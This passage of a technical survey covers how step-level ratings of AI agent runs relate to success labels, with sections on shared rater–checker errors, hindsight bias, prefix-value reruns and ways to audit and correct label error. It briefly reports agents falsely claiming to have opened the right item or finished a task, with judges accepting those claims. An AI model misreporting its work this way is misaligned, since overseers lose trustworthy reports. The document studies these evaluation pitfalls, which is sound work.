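| Is that subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress on it? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete it? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The last two columns report macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall for one answer, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so mistakes on the rarer answer count more than they would in accuracy. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked the subgoal infeasible 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for people, so it caught at most a third of the cases people marked infeasible. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the comparison, scored 46 to 54 on progress, roughly what guessing would achieve if both answers were equally common.

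Agreement was lower (κ = 0.767) in AgentProcessBench, whose annotators rated 8,509 steps as harmful, neutral or effective. Fan and colleagues also tested 20 models as step raters. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human rating on 81.6% of steps, but it found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of trajectories. The two models that the researchers examined most closely rated steps effective too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps. On the longest quarter of trajectories, the models' accuracy on single steps fell by about 4 to 13 percentage points.

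### Why narrow questions produce more agreement

Suppose an agent opens a menu looking for an option that isn't there. One annotator might call this a good action because it ruled out a possibility. Another might call it neutral, and a third might call it a mistake because the option was visible elsewhere. All three can agree about what happened and still rate the action differently, because annotators who are asked only whether an action was good must decide for themselves what it was for and how much foresight to expect.

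The questions in OSWorld-Pro remove some of these decisions. Annotators have a list of subgoals, such as adding an agenda slide to a presentation, and can check whether the slide is there. That is probably why κ is higher for completion than for progress, although the same people labeled the same steps. Progress still requires judgment. Wang and colleagues give the example of an edit that adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug, where a judge could defend either answer about whether the edit made progress. Feasibility is difficult to judge because a subgoal can look impossible until someone finds the right submenu.

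The comparison with AgentProcessBench is less direct, because the tasks differ and κ depends on how common each answer is. Still, narrow questions seem to improve agreement elsewhere. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a κ of 0.84 among three annotators who judged whether actions served the user's task, after another annotator had removed uninformative steps. The reviewers in CUAVerifierBench reached only 0.45 on the broader question of whether a whole run was well conducted.

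The raters agree partly because the four questions record less information about each step. Neither deleting an unrelated file nor clicking on an empty part of the screen makes progress on a subgoal, so the four questions would treat these steps alike, while the AgentProcessBench scale would separate them. Wang and colleagues also left out tasks whose subgoals an agent could complete in any order, which makes it easier to say what each step is for. The κ values might be lower on tasks with many reasonable routes.

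### Good steps don't always add up to finished tasks

In AgentProcessBench, annotators rated a much larger share of steps correct in successful runs than in failed ones. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the shares were 82.3% and 25.5%. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, they were 89.3% and 47.3%. As with GAIA, part of each gap comes from the rule that later steps that depend on a mistake are also rated −1.

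The relation is much weaker across agents in OSWorld-Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the agents' steps, but human annotators decided which subgoals count as feasible in the last column.

| Agent | Steps that made progress | Feasible subgoals completed | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.6% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 80.0% | 54.9% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.7% | 93.2% | 74.4% |

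Qwen's steps made progress slightly more often than Luna's, but Luna finished more than twice as many tasks. One likely reason is that Qwen, like the weakest agent in AgentProcessBench, stopped sooner and so had less chance to make mistakes. Qwen averaged 48.5 steps per task, and Luna averaged 60.2.

The share of productive steps also leaves out any step that targets no subgoal. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 was stuck for 59 steps on actions irrelevant to the goal. If the judge assigned those steps to no subgoal, they would not lower the agent's share, even though a supervisor watching the run would have noticed them.

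These figures are somewhat uncertain because progress is one of the questions the judge did worst on. The judge may also have rated some agents more generously than others. But errors in the progress labels can hardly explain such a large gap in completed tasks.

### When the rater repeats the checker's mistakes

Suppose a researcher turns each trajectory's step ratings into a single approval or rejection. In the 1,000-trajectory example, a perfect rater would agree with the checker on only 83.6% of trajectories. A rater that approved exactly what the checker passes would agree on all 1,000 but misjudge 164 of them. If the researcher chose the rater that agreed more often with the label, they would choose the worse one, as in the case of the careless rater and the hollow solutions.

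A simple formula covers the cases in between. With only two possible verdicts, the rater and the checker disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. Let c be the share of trajectories on which the checker is wrong, r the share on which the rater is wrong, and s the share on which both are wrong. Then:

agreement with the label = 1 − c − r + 2s

A rater can increase its agreement with the checker by becoming less accurate, if its additional mistakes are ones the checker also makes. Each of these shared mistakes raises r and s by the same amount, which raises the agreement, while each additional mistake that only the rater makes lowers it.

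| Rater | Wrong verdicts | Shared with the checker | Agreement with the truth | Agreement with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100% | 83.6% |
| Makes a few unrelated mistakes | 50 | about 8 | 95.0% | 80.2% |
| Repeats half of the checker's mistakes | 82 | 82 | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Copies the checker | 164 | 164 | 83.6% | 100% |

The two most accurate raters agree least with the checker. This could not happen, on average, if label errors were unrelated to the ratings. Agreement of 92% could therefore come from an accurate rater and an accurate checker, or from a rater and a checker that make the same mistakes. Distinguishing these cases requires the true outcomes, because r and s can't be determined from the ratings and labels alone.

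### Where shared mistakes come from

Step ratings and success labels can share an error when an agent takes an unusual but valid path. When an agent changed Chrome's language with shell commands instead of the settings menu, OSWorld's script marked the run as a failure. A step rater who expected the agent to open the menu could easily mark the commands as off-track. These incorrect low ratings would then match the incorrect fail label.

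Rating guidelines can favor one way of doing a task. For each subgoal in OSWorld-Pro, a language model proposed an application, and people checked its choice. An agent that drew a chart with a script instead of the spreadsheet program might therefore get poor progress labels for sound work. The official solutions that Fan and colleagues gave their annotators carry a similar risk. If an official solution is wrong, as some of the answer keys in the original τ-bench were, an annotator who trusts it makes the same mistake as the checker. The annotators had to verify every step independently, and their final labels matched each of the three models whose ratings they could see on only 67% to 72% of steps, so they didn't just copy the models. But Fan and colleagues did not report a test in which annotators worked without the official solutions.

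A second source of shared errors is the agent's own account of its work. In an earlier example, an agent opened the wrong product but wrote that it had opened the one in the second row and second column, and the judge accepted this. A step rater that reads the same sentence may rate the click as correct. The rating and the label would then agree because both rely on the agent's false claim. The rater and the judge are less likely to share this error if they receive different evidence, for example if the rater sees only screenshots and the judge reads the agent's text.

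The most direct source of shared errors is using a single model to produce both the step ratings and the verdict. Fan and colleagues prompted a model to rate every step and then give a final result in the same reply, with a rule that carries a −1 forward to dependent steps. A model that misreads an early tool result may then mark the rest of the run as wrong and conclude, consistently with those ratings, that the task failed. Comparing its step ratings with its own verdict would mainly measure whether the model is consistent.

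Fan and colleagues avoided that comparison when they used the models to choose among eight attempts at each GAIA question, because they scored the choices against the benchmark's expected answers. For all five models, keeping only the attempts the model judged successful and then choosing among them by its step ratings worked better than using its final verdict alone, by 1.9 to 15.1 percentage points. The published percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the smallest gain is one question. Still, the result suggests that step ratings can contain information that the same model's verdict lacks.

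Using a second model doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked several OpenAI models to find the first mistake in 57 runs by a coding agent. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 runs, while GPT-5.5 and the older o3 agreed on only 21. If one GPT-6 model rated the steps and the other supplied the success label, their agreement would be weak evidence that either was right.

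### Ratings made with the ending in view

A rater who knows that a run failed will tend to look for the step that explains the failure. Suppose two runs begin with the same ten steps, and then one succeeds and the other fails. A rater who has read both to the end may rate those ten steps lower in the failed run. The ratings would then correlate with success only because the rater knew the outcome, so they would not help a supervisor who has to approve each step before seeing the next.

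He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, tested how a judge's verdict changes when it can see the steps after the one it is scoring. Their collection has 499 runs in which an agent reads a reported problem and searches a software project for the files that need changing. On 70 of these runs, they asked GPT-5.5 to choose the step to blame. They kept the model and instructions the same and changed only whether the judge could see the later steps.

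With the later steps visible, the blame moved towards the end by 0.537 of the run's length (95% interval 0.459 to 0.610), or about 11 steps in a run of 20. It moved later in 59 of the 70 runs, stayed in place in ten and moved earlier in one. Repeating the test with three judges on 23 runs gave average shifts of 0.39 to 0.53, so the effect isn't limited to one model.

When the judge could see the whole run, 90.0% of the steps it chose opened or revealed a file the agent was supposed to find, although such steps made up only 41.3% of the total. Among those, it favored the late ones. He et al. conclude that a judge with the full record picks steps that are relevant to the topic, which are not necessarily the steps that changed the result.

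The experiment shows that the ending affects where a judge puts the blame, but not that the earlier choice was the better one. A judge that sees only the first few steps may blame one of them for lack of alternatives, and some mistakes can't be recognized until their consequences appear. He and colleagues tried to measure the true effect of individual steps by rerunning the agent from 190 intermediate points. None of the estimated effects remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so the study had no reliable reference for deciding which choice was correct.

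They also measured the location of blame, not the average rating of a run, so the size of the shift can't be converted into an estimate of how much hindsight inflates an AUC. Researchers could measure that directly by collecting two sets of ratings for the same steps, one with the rest of the run visible and one without, and comparing both with the same labels. The prompt in AgentProcessBench tells the model to avoid hindsight and judge each step by what was known at the time. But the model can still see the whole trajectory, and telling it to ignore the ending may not work as well as removing the ending.

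### Rerunning the agent from intermediate steps

Shen and colleagues replace the question "was this step a mistake?" with one that they can test by experiment. They restore the state of a failed run after a given step and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of these continuations that succeed is an estimate of the prefix value, which they define as:

V(hₜ) = the probability that this agent succeeds if it continues after step t with its remaining budget of steps

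The loss from step t is the drop V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). V starts at the agent's pass rate on the task and is zero at the end of a failed run, so the drops over a failed run add up to the pass rate. If V falls from 40% to 35%, then to 5% and finally to zero, the middle drop accounts for three-quarters of the total loss.

To restore a state, the researchers rerun the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and check that every output matches the original. They then run at least eight continuations from points along the run, and 32 on either side of the largest drop in success rate they find. Analyzing one failed run takes 331 continuations on average. In one matplotlib task, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded from just before the sixth step, and none of 32 succeeded from just after it. That step was only a file search, but it led the agent to the wrong part of the code.

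The main experiment covers 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified by an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. Four OpenAI models marked the first mistake in these runs, and one person with a software background did the same for 30 of them. The table shows where their answers fell relative to the largest drop. The point of no return is the step after which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence.

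| Position of the marked step | Four model judges | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 | 3 |
| At the largest drop | 7 | 2 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 |
| No mistake found | 26 | 7 |
| Total | 188 | 30 |

For 66% of the steps the judges marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The same was true of five of the ten human labels the researchers tested this way. The judges' results were similar on 60 failed runs by a weaker agent.

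The labels were also little use for deciding when to restart the agent. Restarting at the point indicated by the measured values raised the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a judge's label lowered it to between 36% and 41%. The drop was partly because the two GPT-6 judges also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, so following their labels would have restarted runs that were going well. These success rates are calculated from the measured values and assume that the value-based rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. When the researchers actually restarted the agent 240 times, 39% of the new runs passed, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued.

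The 66% can't be read as the share of labels that are wrong, because V depends on what this particular agent usually does. If the agent makes the same bad edit in nine of ten continuations, and that edit always ruins the task, its chance of success just before the edit is at most 10%. The edit can't lower that chance by more than 10 percentage points, but a rater who calls it a serious mistake is right. Likewise, a judge that finds a mistake in a successful run may be correct, since Fan and colleagues' annotators marked 4% to 14% of the steps in successful runs as wrong.

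Random variation can also cause errors. The researchers tested the marked steps with as few as 16 continuations on each side, and with that few, a real fall from 30% to 20% would show up as no fall about a third of the time. Larger falls would be harder to miss, but only four of the 95 distinct steps they tested for the judges showed a fall of 20 points or more.

Many runs may have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually over several steps. In simulations based on the measured curves, the researchers' method found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, so even a perfect judge would not have matched their estimates consistently. The low score of 7 in 188 therefore reflects the difficulty of the question as well as the quality of the answers.

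The method also needs tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Of the 150 tasks in the sample, the agent passed 77 in all eight attempts and failed 28 every time, and only 21 had results mixed enough to use. Selecting tasks this way may partly explain why Shen and colleagues could measure drops while He and colleagues, who used eight continuations per point and did not select tasks this way, could not.

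### The reruns depend on the same tests

A prefix value is an estimate of how often the agent passes the final check, and the official SWE-bench tests decide every continuation. If the tests pass a share R of true successes and a share F of true failures, regardless of how the agent reached them, then:

measured V = F + (R − F) × true V

Every measured drop is the true drop multiplied by R − F, the checker's recall minus its false-accept rate. With the example checker's recall of 56% and false-accept rate of 4.6%, a true drop of 30 points would appear as about 15. The largest drop would still appear in the same place.

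On coding tasks, however, the errors are concentrated in particular tests and can change where V drops. In the pylint task described earlier, an agent fails if it gives its new function any name other than get_annotation. If it chooses another name and its continuations keep it, V falls to zero at that step, which makes a harmless choice of name look like the decisive mistake. A weak test that accepts an incomplete fix can instead keep V high after the agent has misunderstood the problem.

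The selection of tasks may make this worse. Shen and colleagues kept tasks that their agent passed in two to six of eight attempts. A test that accepts only one of several reasonable solutions produces this pattern of occasional success. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also focused on tasks that a model did not solve consistently, and it found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Shen and colleagues re-evaluated 46 patches and got the same verdict every time, but that shows only that the tests are consistent.

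Step ratings that agree with prefix values could therefore still share the checker's mistakes. The risk is greatest for raters trained on those values. Developers often train step-rating models on whether continuations from a given point reach a correct final answer, according to He and colleagues. A model trained this way on the pylint task could learn to mark down every function name except get_annotation, and its ratings would then predict the test result very well.

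## Measuring and correcting label error

A researcher can detect shared errors only by finding out what really happened in the trajectories. Reviewing all of them would make the checker unnecessary, but a well-chosen sample is enough to estimate how often the checker errs and to repeat the step-rating comparison with better labels.

### Designing the audit

The sample needs both passes and fails, because an audit of fails alone can't find false accepts. It should also cover every agent and task type in the comparison, since a checker can miss far more of one agent's successes than another's. Researchers can do both by dividing the trajectories into strata, such as one agent's passes on shopping tasks, and sampling randomly from each.

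An audit with too few successes can't precisely estimate how often a judge rejects correct answers. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with human annotators on 48 of 50 answers, but the annotators considered only seven of the 50 correct. The judge accepted six of those seven, so its recall could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

Two reviewers should label each sampled trajectory separately, using written criteria and the full record, including screenshots. They shouldn't see the checker's verdict, which might sway them, or the step ratings, which their labels are meant to test. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), two of the researchers independently labeled 50 cases from the agents' raw transcripts and settled their disagreements without looking at the judge's labels. By contrast, the labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're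 Hallucinating?* (2026) showed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls the human labels towards it.

The researchers should also keep both reviewers' first verdicts. *MemGuard* (2026) reports that its two annotators agreed on 724 of 800 agent trajectories (κ = 0.82) before they discussed the rest. That audit sampled by verdict, as recommended here, but its annotators were asked whether the evidence supported the verifier's label, so they can't have been blind to that label.

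Reviewers need a separate category for broken tasks, which are easy to mistake for agent failures. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects that researchers found in their own benchmark's checkers, all but one of which they had first blamed on the model. One useful warning sign was that several separately written solutions agreed with each other but not with the expected answer. Researchers should report the step-rating comparison both with and without the broken tasks.

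### How many trajectories to review

If the checker is wrong on a share p of a stratum, an estimate from n randomly chosen trajectories has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Setting that distance equal to the desired margin d and solving for n gives:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate of about 15% to within 5 percentage points requires about 196 trajectories per stratum (n = 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025).

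A smaller sample is enough if the researcher only wants to know about a limited set of trajectories. For a stratum of N trajectories, the required number drops from n to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N). The 1,000-trajectory example has 200 passes and 800 fails, so the researcher would need to review about 100 passes and 160 fails. The researcher would still need 196 of each to estimate how the checker will perform on future runs.

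An audit that samples by verdict measures the share of passes and the share of fails that are wrong. Calculating recall, the share of successful trajectories labeled as passes, also requires scaling up the counts, because the sample contains half of the passes (100 of 200) but only a fifth of the fails (160 of 800). If reviewers find 16 wrong passes and 26 wrong fails in the sample, the 84 correct passes scale up to 168 and the 26 wrong fails to 130. Recall is then 168/298, or 56%.

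The number of trajectories to review grows quickly with the number of strata. Four agents, three task types and two verdicts make 24 strata, so reviewing 196 trajectories in each would require 4,704. A researcher who mainly wants to compare agents could instead review 196 passes and 196 fails per agent, spread over the task types, or 1,568 in total. Attempts at the same task often share a label error, so sampling many tasks is better than sampling many attempts at a few.

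### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It applies equally to an imperfect checker. With R for the checker's recall and F for its false-accept rate, as before:

observed pass rate = R × true success rate + F × (1 − true success rate)

Solving for the true success rate gives:

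true success rate = (observed pass rate − F) / (R − F)

In the 1,000-trajectory example, the observed rate is 20%, R is 56% and F is 4.6%. The corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.046) / (0.56 − 0.046), or 30%, which is the true value.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. The interval has to allow for uncertainty in R and F as well as in the pass rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which studies reviews of scientific papers, accounts for this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole papers and the judge's error rates and recalculating the result each time. For agents, the equivalent would be to resample whole tasks.

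The formula assumes that R and F are the same for the trajectories being corrected as for the audited ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when this is false, using two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the two judges' uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

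The same thing would happen on WebArena, where the checkers scored Qwen2.5-VL about four points above GPT-4o, although the experts had found GPT-4o better. With the checkers' overall error rates on that benchmark, the formula gives 37% for GPT-4o and 46% for Qwen2.5-VL, a false lead of nine points. A shared correction divides the gap between two agents by R − F, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking and can only widen the gap. The audit therefore has to cover each agent.

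Using separate error rates for each model removed that bias in Fiedler's test, but the resulting intervals were about 100 points wide or more. When R − F is small, dividing by it magnifies sampling error. The correction is also unreliable when error rates are estimated from very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate was based on three labels, and the paper reports that three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

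The formula also cannot recover errors that a judge never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that handle customers' transactions over several turns. In one batch, the judge flagged no defects, so the corrected defect rate was zero or less, even though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need R and F. It starts from the average of the cheap labels, whether from a script or a judge, and adds the average difference between expert and cheap labels on an audited subset:

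corrected rate = average cheap label + average of (expert label − cheap label) on the audited subset

With success coded as 1 and failure as 0, each false reject adds 1 to the sum of differences (audited label minus original label), and each false accept subtracts 1. If a researcher audits a random 260 of the 1,000 trajectories, they should expect to find about 34 false rejects and 8 false accepts. The average difference is then 26/260, or 10 percentage points, which raises the estimated pass rate from 20% to 30%.

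This works even if the checker's errors vary between tasks, as long as the audited trajectories are a random sample of the ones in question and the expert labels are right. If researchers sample passes and fails at different rates, they have to weight each audited trajectory by the number of trajectories it represents. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation also assume a sampling plan fixed in advance. Researchers who decide what to review next based on the errors found so far need a different version of the method.

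Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two corrections with a tuned version called PPI++, which gives the cheap labels less weight when they are less informative. Their formulas give these approximate margins for the example, with 260 randomly chosen trajectories audited and 740 not:

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin, in points |
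|---|---|---|
| Checker's labels on all 1,000 | 20% | ±2.5 |
| Expert labels on the 260 alone | 30% | ±5.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | ±9.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30% | ±5.6 |
| PPI++ | 30% | ±4.8 |

Using the checker alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong number. The untuned method does no better than ignoring the checker and averaging the 260 expert labels, and Rogan–Gladen does considerably worse. Only PPI++ benefits somewhat from the 740 unaudited trajectories.

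Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on people's choices between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a tenth of the data had human labels, which was only 41 to 49 labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for the untuned method and 27 to 30 for PPI++. A standard interval from the human labels alone would be narrower, at about 23 to 26 points, because the judges were too close to guessing for their verdicts to help.

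Other results are also mixed. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank models on three sets of exam-style questions, with expert labels for 5% of the answers. The intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8. None of these studies used agent trajectories.

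### Dawid–Skene models

Dawid–Skene models, which date from 1979, estimate error rates without any reference labels. They require several labellers for the same trajectories, such as a script, a language-model judge and a human reviewer. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take the majority verdict on each trajectory as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each labeller with that guess to estimate its recall and false-accept rate.
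3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each trajectory truly succeeded.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

For example, assume that 30% of trajectories succeed and that the estimated rates for the script are those of the example checker. The judge passes 83% of successes and 13% of failures, as the GPT-4o judge with the page structure did in the study by Lù and colleagues. If the script fails a trajectory and the judge passes it, the probability of success is:

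(0.3 × 0.44 × 0.83) / (0.3 × 0.44 × 0.83 + 0.7 × 0.954 × 0.13) = 56%

This calculation multiplies the labellers' rates together. It therefore assumes, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states, that judges are conditionally independent given the true label, meaning that among trajectories with the same true outcome, one labeller's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under this assumption, a pass from a second judge with the same rates raises the probability from 56% to 89%. But if the second judge always repeats the first one's verdict, its pass adds no information and the probability should stay at 56%.

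Shared errors also distort the estimated rates. If two judges often both accept an agent's false claim that it finished, they will outvote a human reviewer who noticed the problem. The procedure then counts the reviewer's correct verdicts as mistakes and gives that reviewer less weight.

Agreement patterns alone can't rule out correlated errors between labellers. Two labellers give three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns (the success rate and two error rates for each labeller). Three labellers give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the rates but leaves no spare data to test whether the labellers' errors are independent.

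Language-model judges share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

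A Dawid–Skene model was right on 70.7% of those pairs, slightly below the 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another of Kohli's datasets, the model was slightly better than the vote, at 89.5% to 88.7%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only when the analysis ignored the shared errors.

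Neither study tested judges of agent trajectories. A script, a person and a model may share fewer errors than nine language models, but a researcher would need some audited trajectories to check this.

### A corrected success rate leaves wrong labels in place

In the example, the corrections raise the success rate from 20% to 30%, which means there are 100 more successes than passes. That is the difference between 132 false rejects and 32 false accepts. The corrections don't show which trajectories have the wrong label, so a comparison with step ratings still uses all 164 wrong labels.

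The two kinds of error partly cancel in the overall rate, as they did on WebArena. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so the overall rate was off by only 4 points even though 12% of the labels were wrong.

An audit lets a researcher attach a probability to each unaudited label. In the example, a trajectory labeled a pass has an 84% chance of being a true success, and one labeled a fail has a 16.5% chance. But every fail gets the same 16.5%, whether the agent did the task perfectly or never started, so the probability adds no information about a single trajectory beyond its original label.

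### Repeating the step-rating comparison

The most direct remedy is to compare the step ratings with the expert labels on the audited trajectories. If the researcher sampled 100 of 200 passes and 160 of 800 fails, each audited pass stands for two trajectories and each audited fail for five. These weights are the inverse of the sampling probabilities. Chen and colleagues give a formula that uses such weights for averages. The AUC is an average over pairs of a success and a failure, so the natural extension is to weight each pair by the product of its two weights:

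weighted AUC = total weight of the pairs in which the success has the higher score / total weight of all pairs

Ties count half, as before. The weights matter if the ratings work better on some successes than others. For instance, raters may easily recognize a success when the agent took the usual route, which the checker also accepts. Suppose the AUC is 0.85 for successes the checker passed and 0.65 for successes it rejected. The rejected successes make up 44% of all successes but only about 24% of the successes in the audit. The unweighted AUC would be 0.80, while the correct value is 0.76.

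The researcher should then repeat the calculation on the same trajectories with the checker's labels and with those of any language-model judge, and report all the results. Because the trajectories are the same, any differences between the results must come from the labels.

These results also test whether the ratings share the checker's errors. If the weighted AUC is 0.80 with the expert labels, the formula derived earlier gives about 0.70 with the example checker's labels, assuming the checker's errors are unrelated to the ratings. A result near 0.70 is consistent with unrelated errors. If the AUC stays at 0.80 or rises, the ratings probably share some of the checker's mistakes. If it falls well below 0.70, the checker may be rejecting the successes that the raters scored highest.

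With 260 audited trajectories, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.80 is roughly 0.74 to 0.86. That is too wide to detect small differences between raters or between label sources, though it would distinguish 0.80 from 0.70. The audit corrects only the success labels. If the reviewers misjudged some outcomes, or the step ratings are unreliable, the measured link between step ratings and success will still be inaccurate.

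### BenchGuard and automated audits

Some label errors come from faults in the task or checker that a language model can find by reading the files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model each task's instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment description. The model traces the solution and the script, looks for contradictions between the four inputs, and merges findings that a single fix would resolve. Each finding comes with the relevant lines of code, a severity and a confidence level, for an expert to check. Researchers can add an agent's program as further evidence.

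The researchers ran five models on two benchmarks. One of them, ScienceAgentBench, has 102 data-analysis tasks, which its developers and nine subject experts had already reviewed. The audit found 12 defects, and the developers confirmed all of them. In one task, the instruction named one data file but the reference solution read another. In another task, the agent had to list drugs by a code for their chemical structure, but the grading script looked for their names.

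Claude Opus 4.6 found ten of these 12 defects by itself. But the 12 came from the audit, so this doesn't show what share of all defects BenchGuard finds. The test on BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, is better evidence because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks to address 24 separate problems. Between them, the five models exactly identified 20 of these problems (83.3%), and the best single model identified 13.

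Tu and colleagues did not measure the rate of false alarms. On BIXBench, the models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, and 272 of these matched none of the experts' revisions even partially. The researchers sorted the unmatched findings by hand:

| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about scoring without demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
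| Request for information the environment already supplies | 44 |
| Valid clarification that doesn't affect the score | 44 |
| Strong possible contradiction that changes the answer | 24 |

The last 24 findings describe five distinct problems, which nobody has confirmed. One is a reference solution that silently drops two samples. All five models flagged this error, but the experts missed it. The other 248 findings, about 65% of the total, gave no good reason to change a label. An expert therefore has to sort through many unhelpful findings, although this took less than an hour.

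A third audit, of a benchmark called ProgramBench, produced 114 likely findings. The maintainers have confirmed an unspecified number of them. Tu and colleagues leave web, desktop and repository issue-fixing benchmarks to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how well BenchGuard works on WebArena, OSWorld or SWE-bench.

*Veritas* (2026) uses a stricter standard for confirming faults. One model reads the checker's code and reports suspected defects, and a second tries to refute them. A finding counts only if someone has run a counterexample against the real checker and the checker gave the wrong verdict. One audit covered a script that scores lists of genes but ignores wrong entries, so listing too many doesn't lower an agent's score. Running the counterexample proves that the fault exists but, as with BenchGuard, doesn't show how often agents encounter it. Measuring that requires a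 sample of real trajectories.

### The cost of an audit and of more trajectories

Having two people review 260 trajectories would take about 87 person-hours if each review takes ten minutes, though long desktop runs may take longer. By comparison, the step labels of OSWorld-Pro took more than 5,000 person-hours. BenchGuard costs far less than human review, at under $15 for all five models on 50 tasks, so it makes sense to run it first and remove the broken tasks it finds before paying people to review attempts at them.

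Adding unaudited trajectories helps when the labels are already good, or when the researcher only needs to rank two raters and has reason to think the label errors are unrelated to both. Otherwise, it only narrows the confidence interval around a wrong AUC.

Even for estimating the success rate, unaudited trajectories add limited information. The example checker's labels have a correlation of 0.59 with the truth, so PPI++ can remove at most about 35% of the variance (0.59 squared). With unlimited unaudited trajectories, the 260 audited ones would be only as informative as about 400 audited trajectories would be on their own. Kohli cites a more general result by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

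A researcher who can't do a full audit can start by having reviewers check 20 randomly chosen fail verdicts. If 15% of the checker's fail verdicts are wrong, the reviewers have about a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong verdict in the sample.
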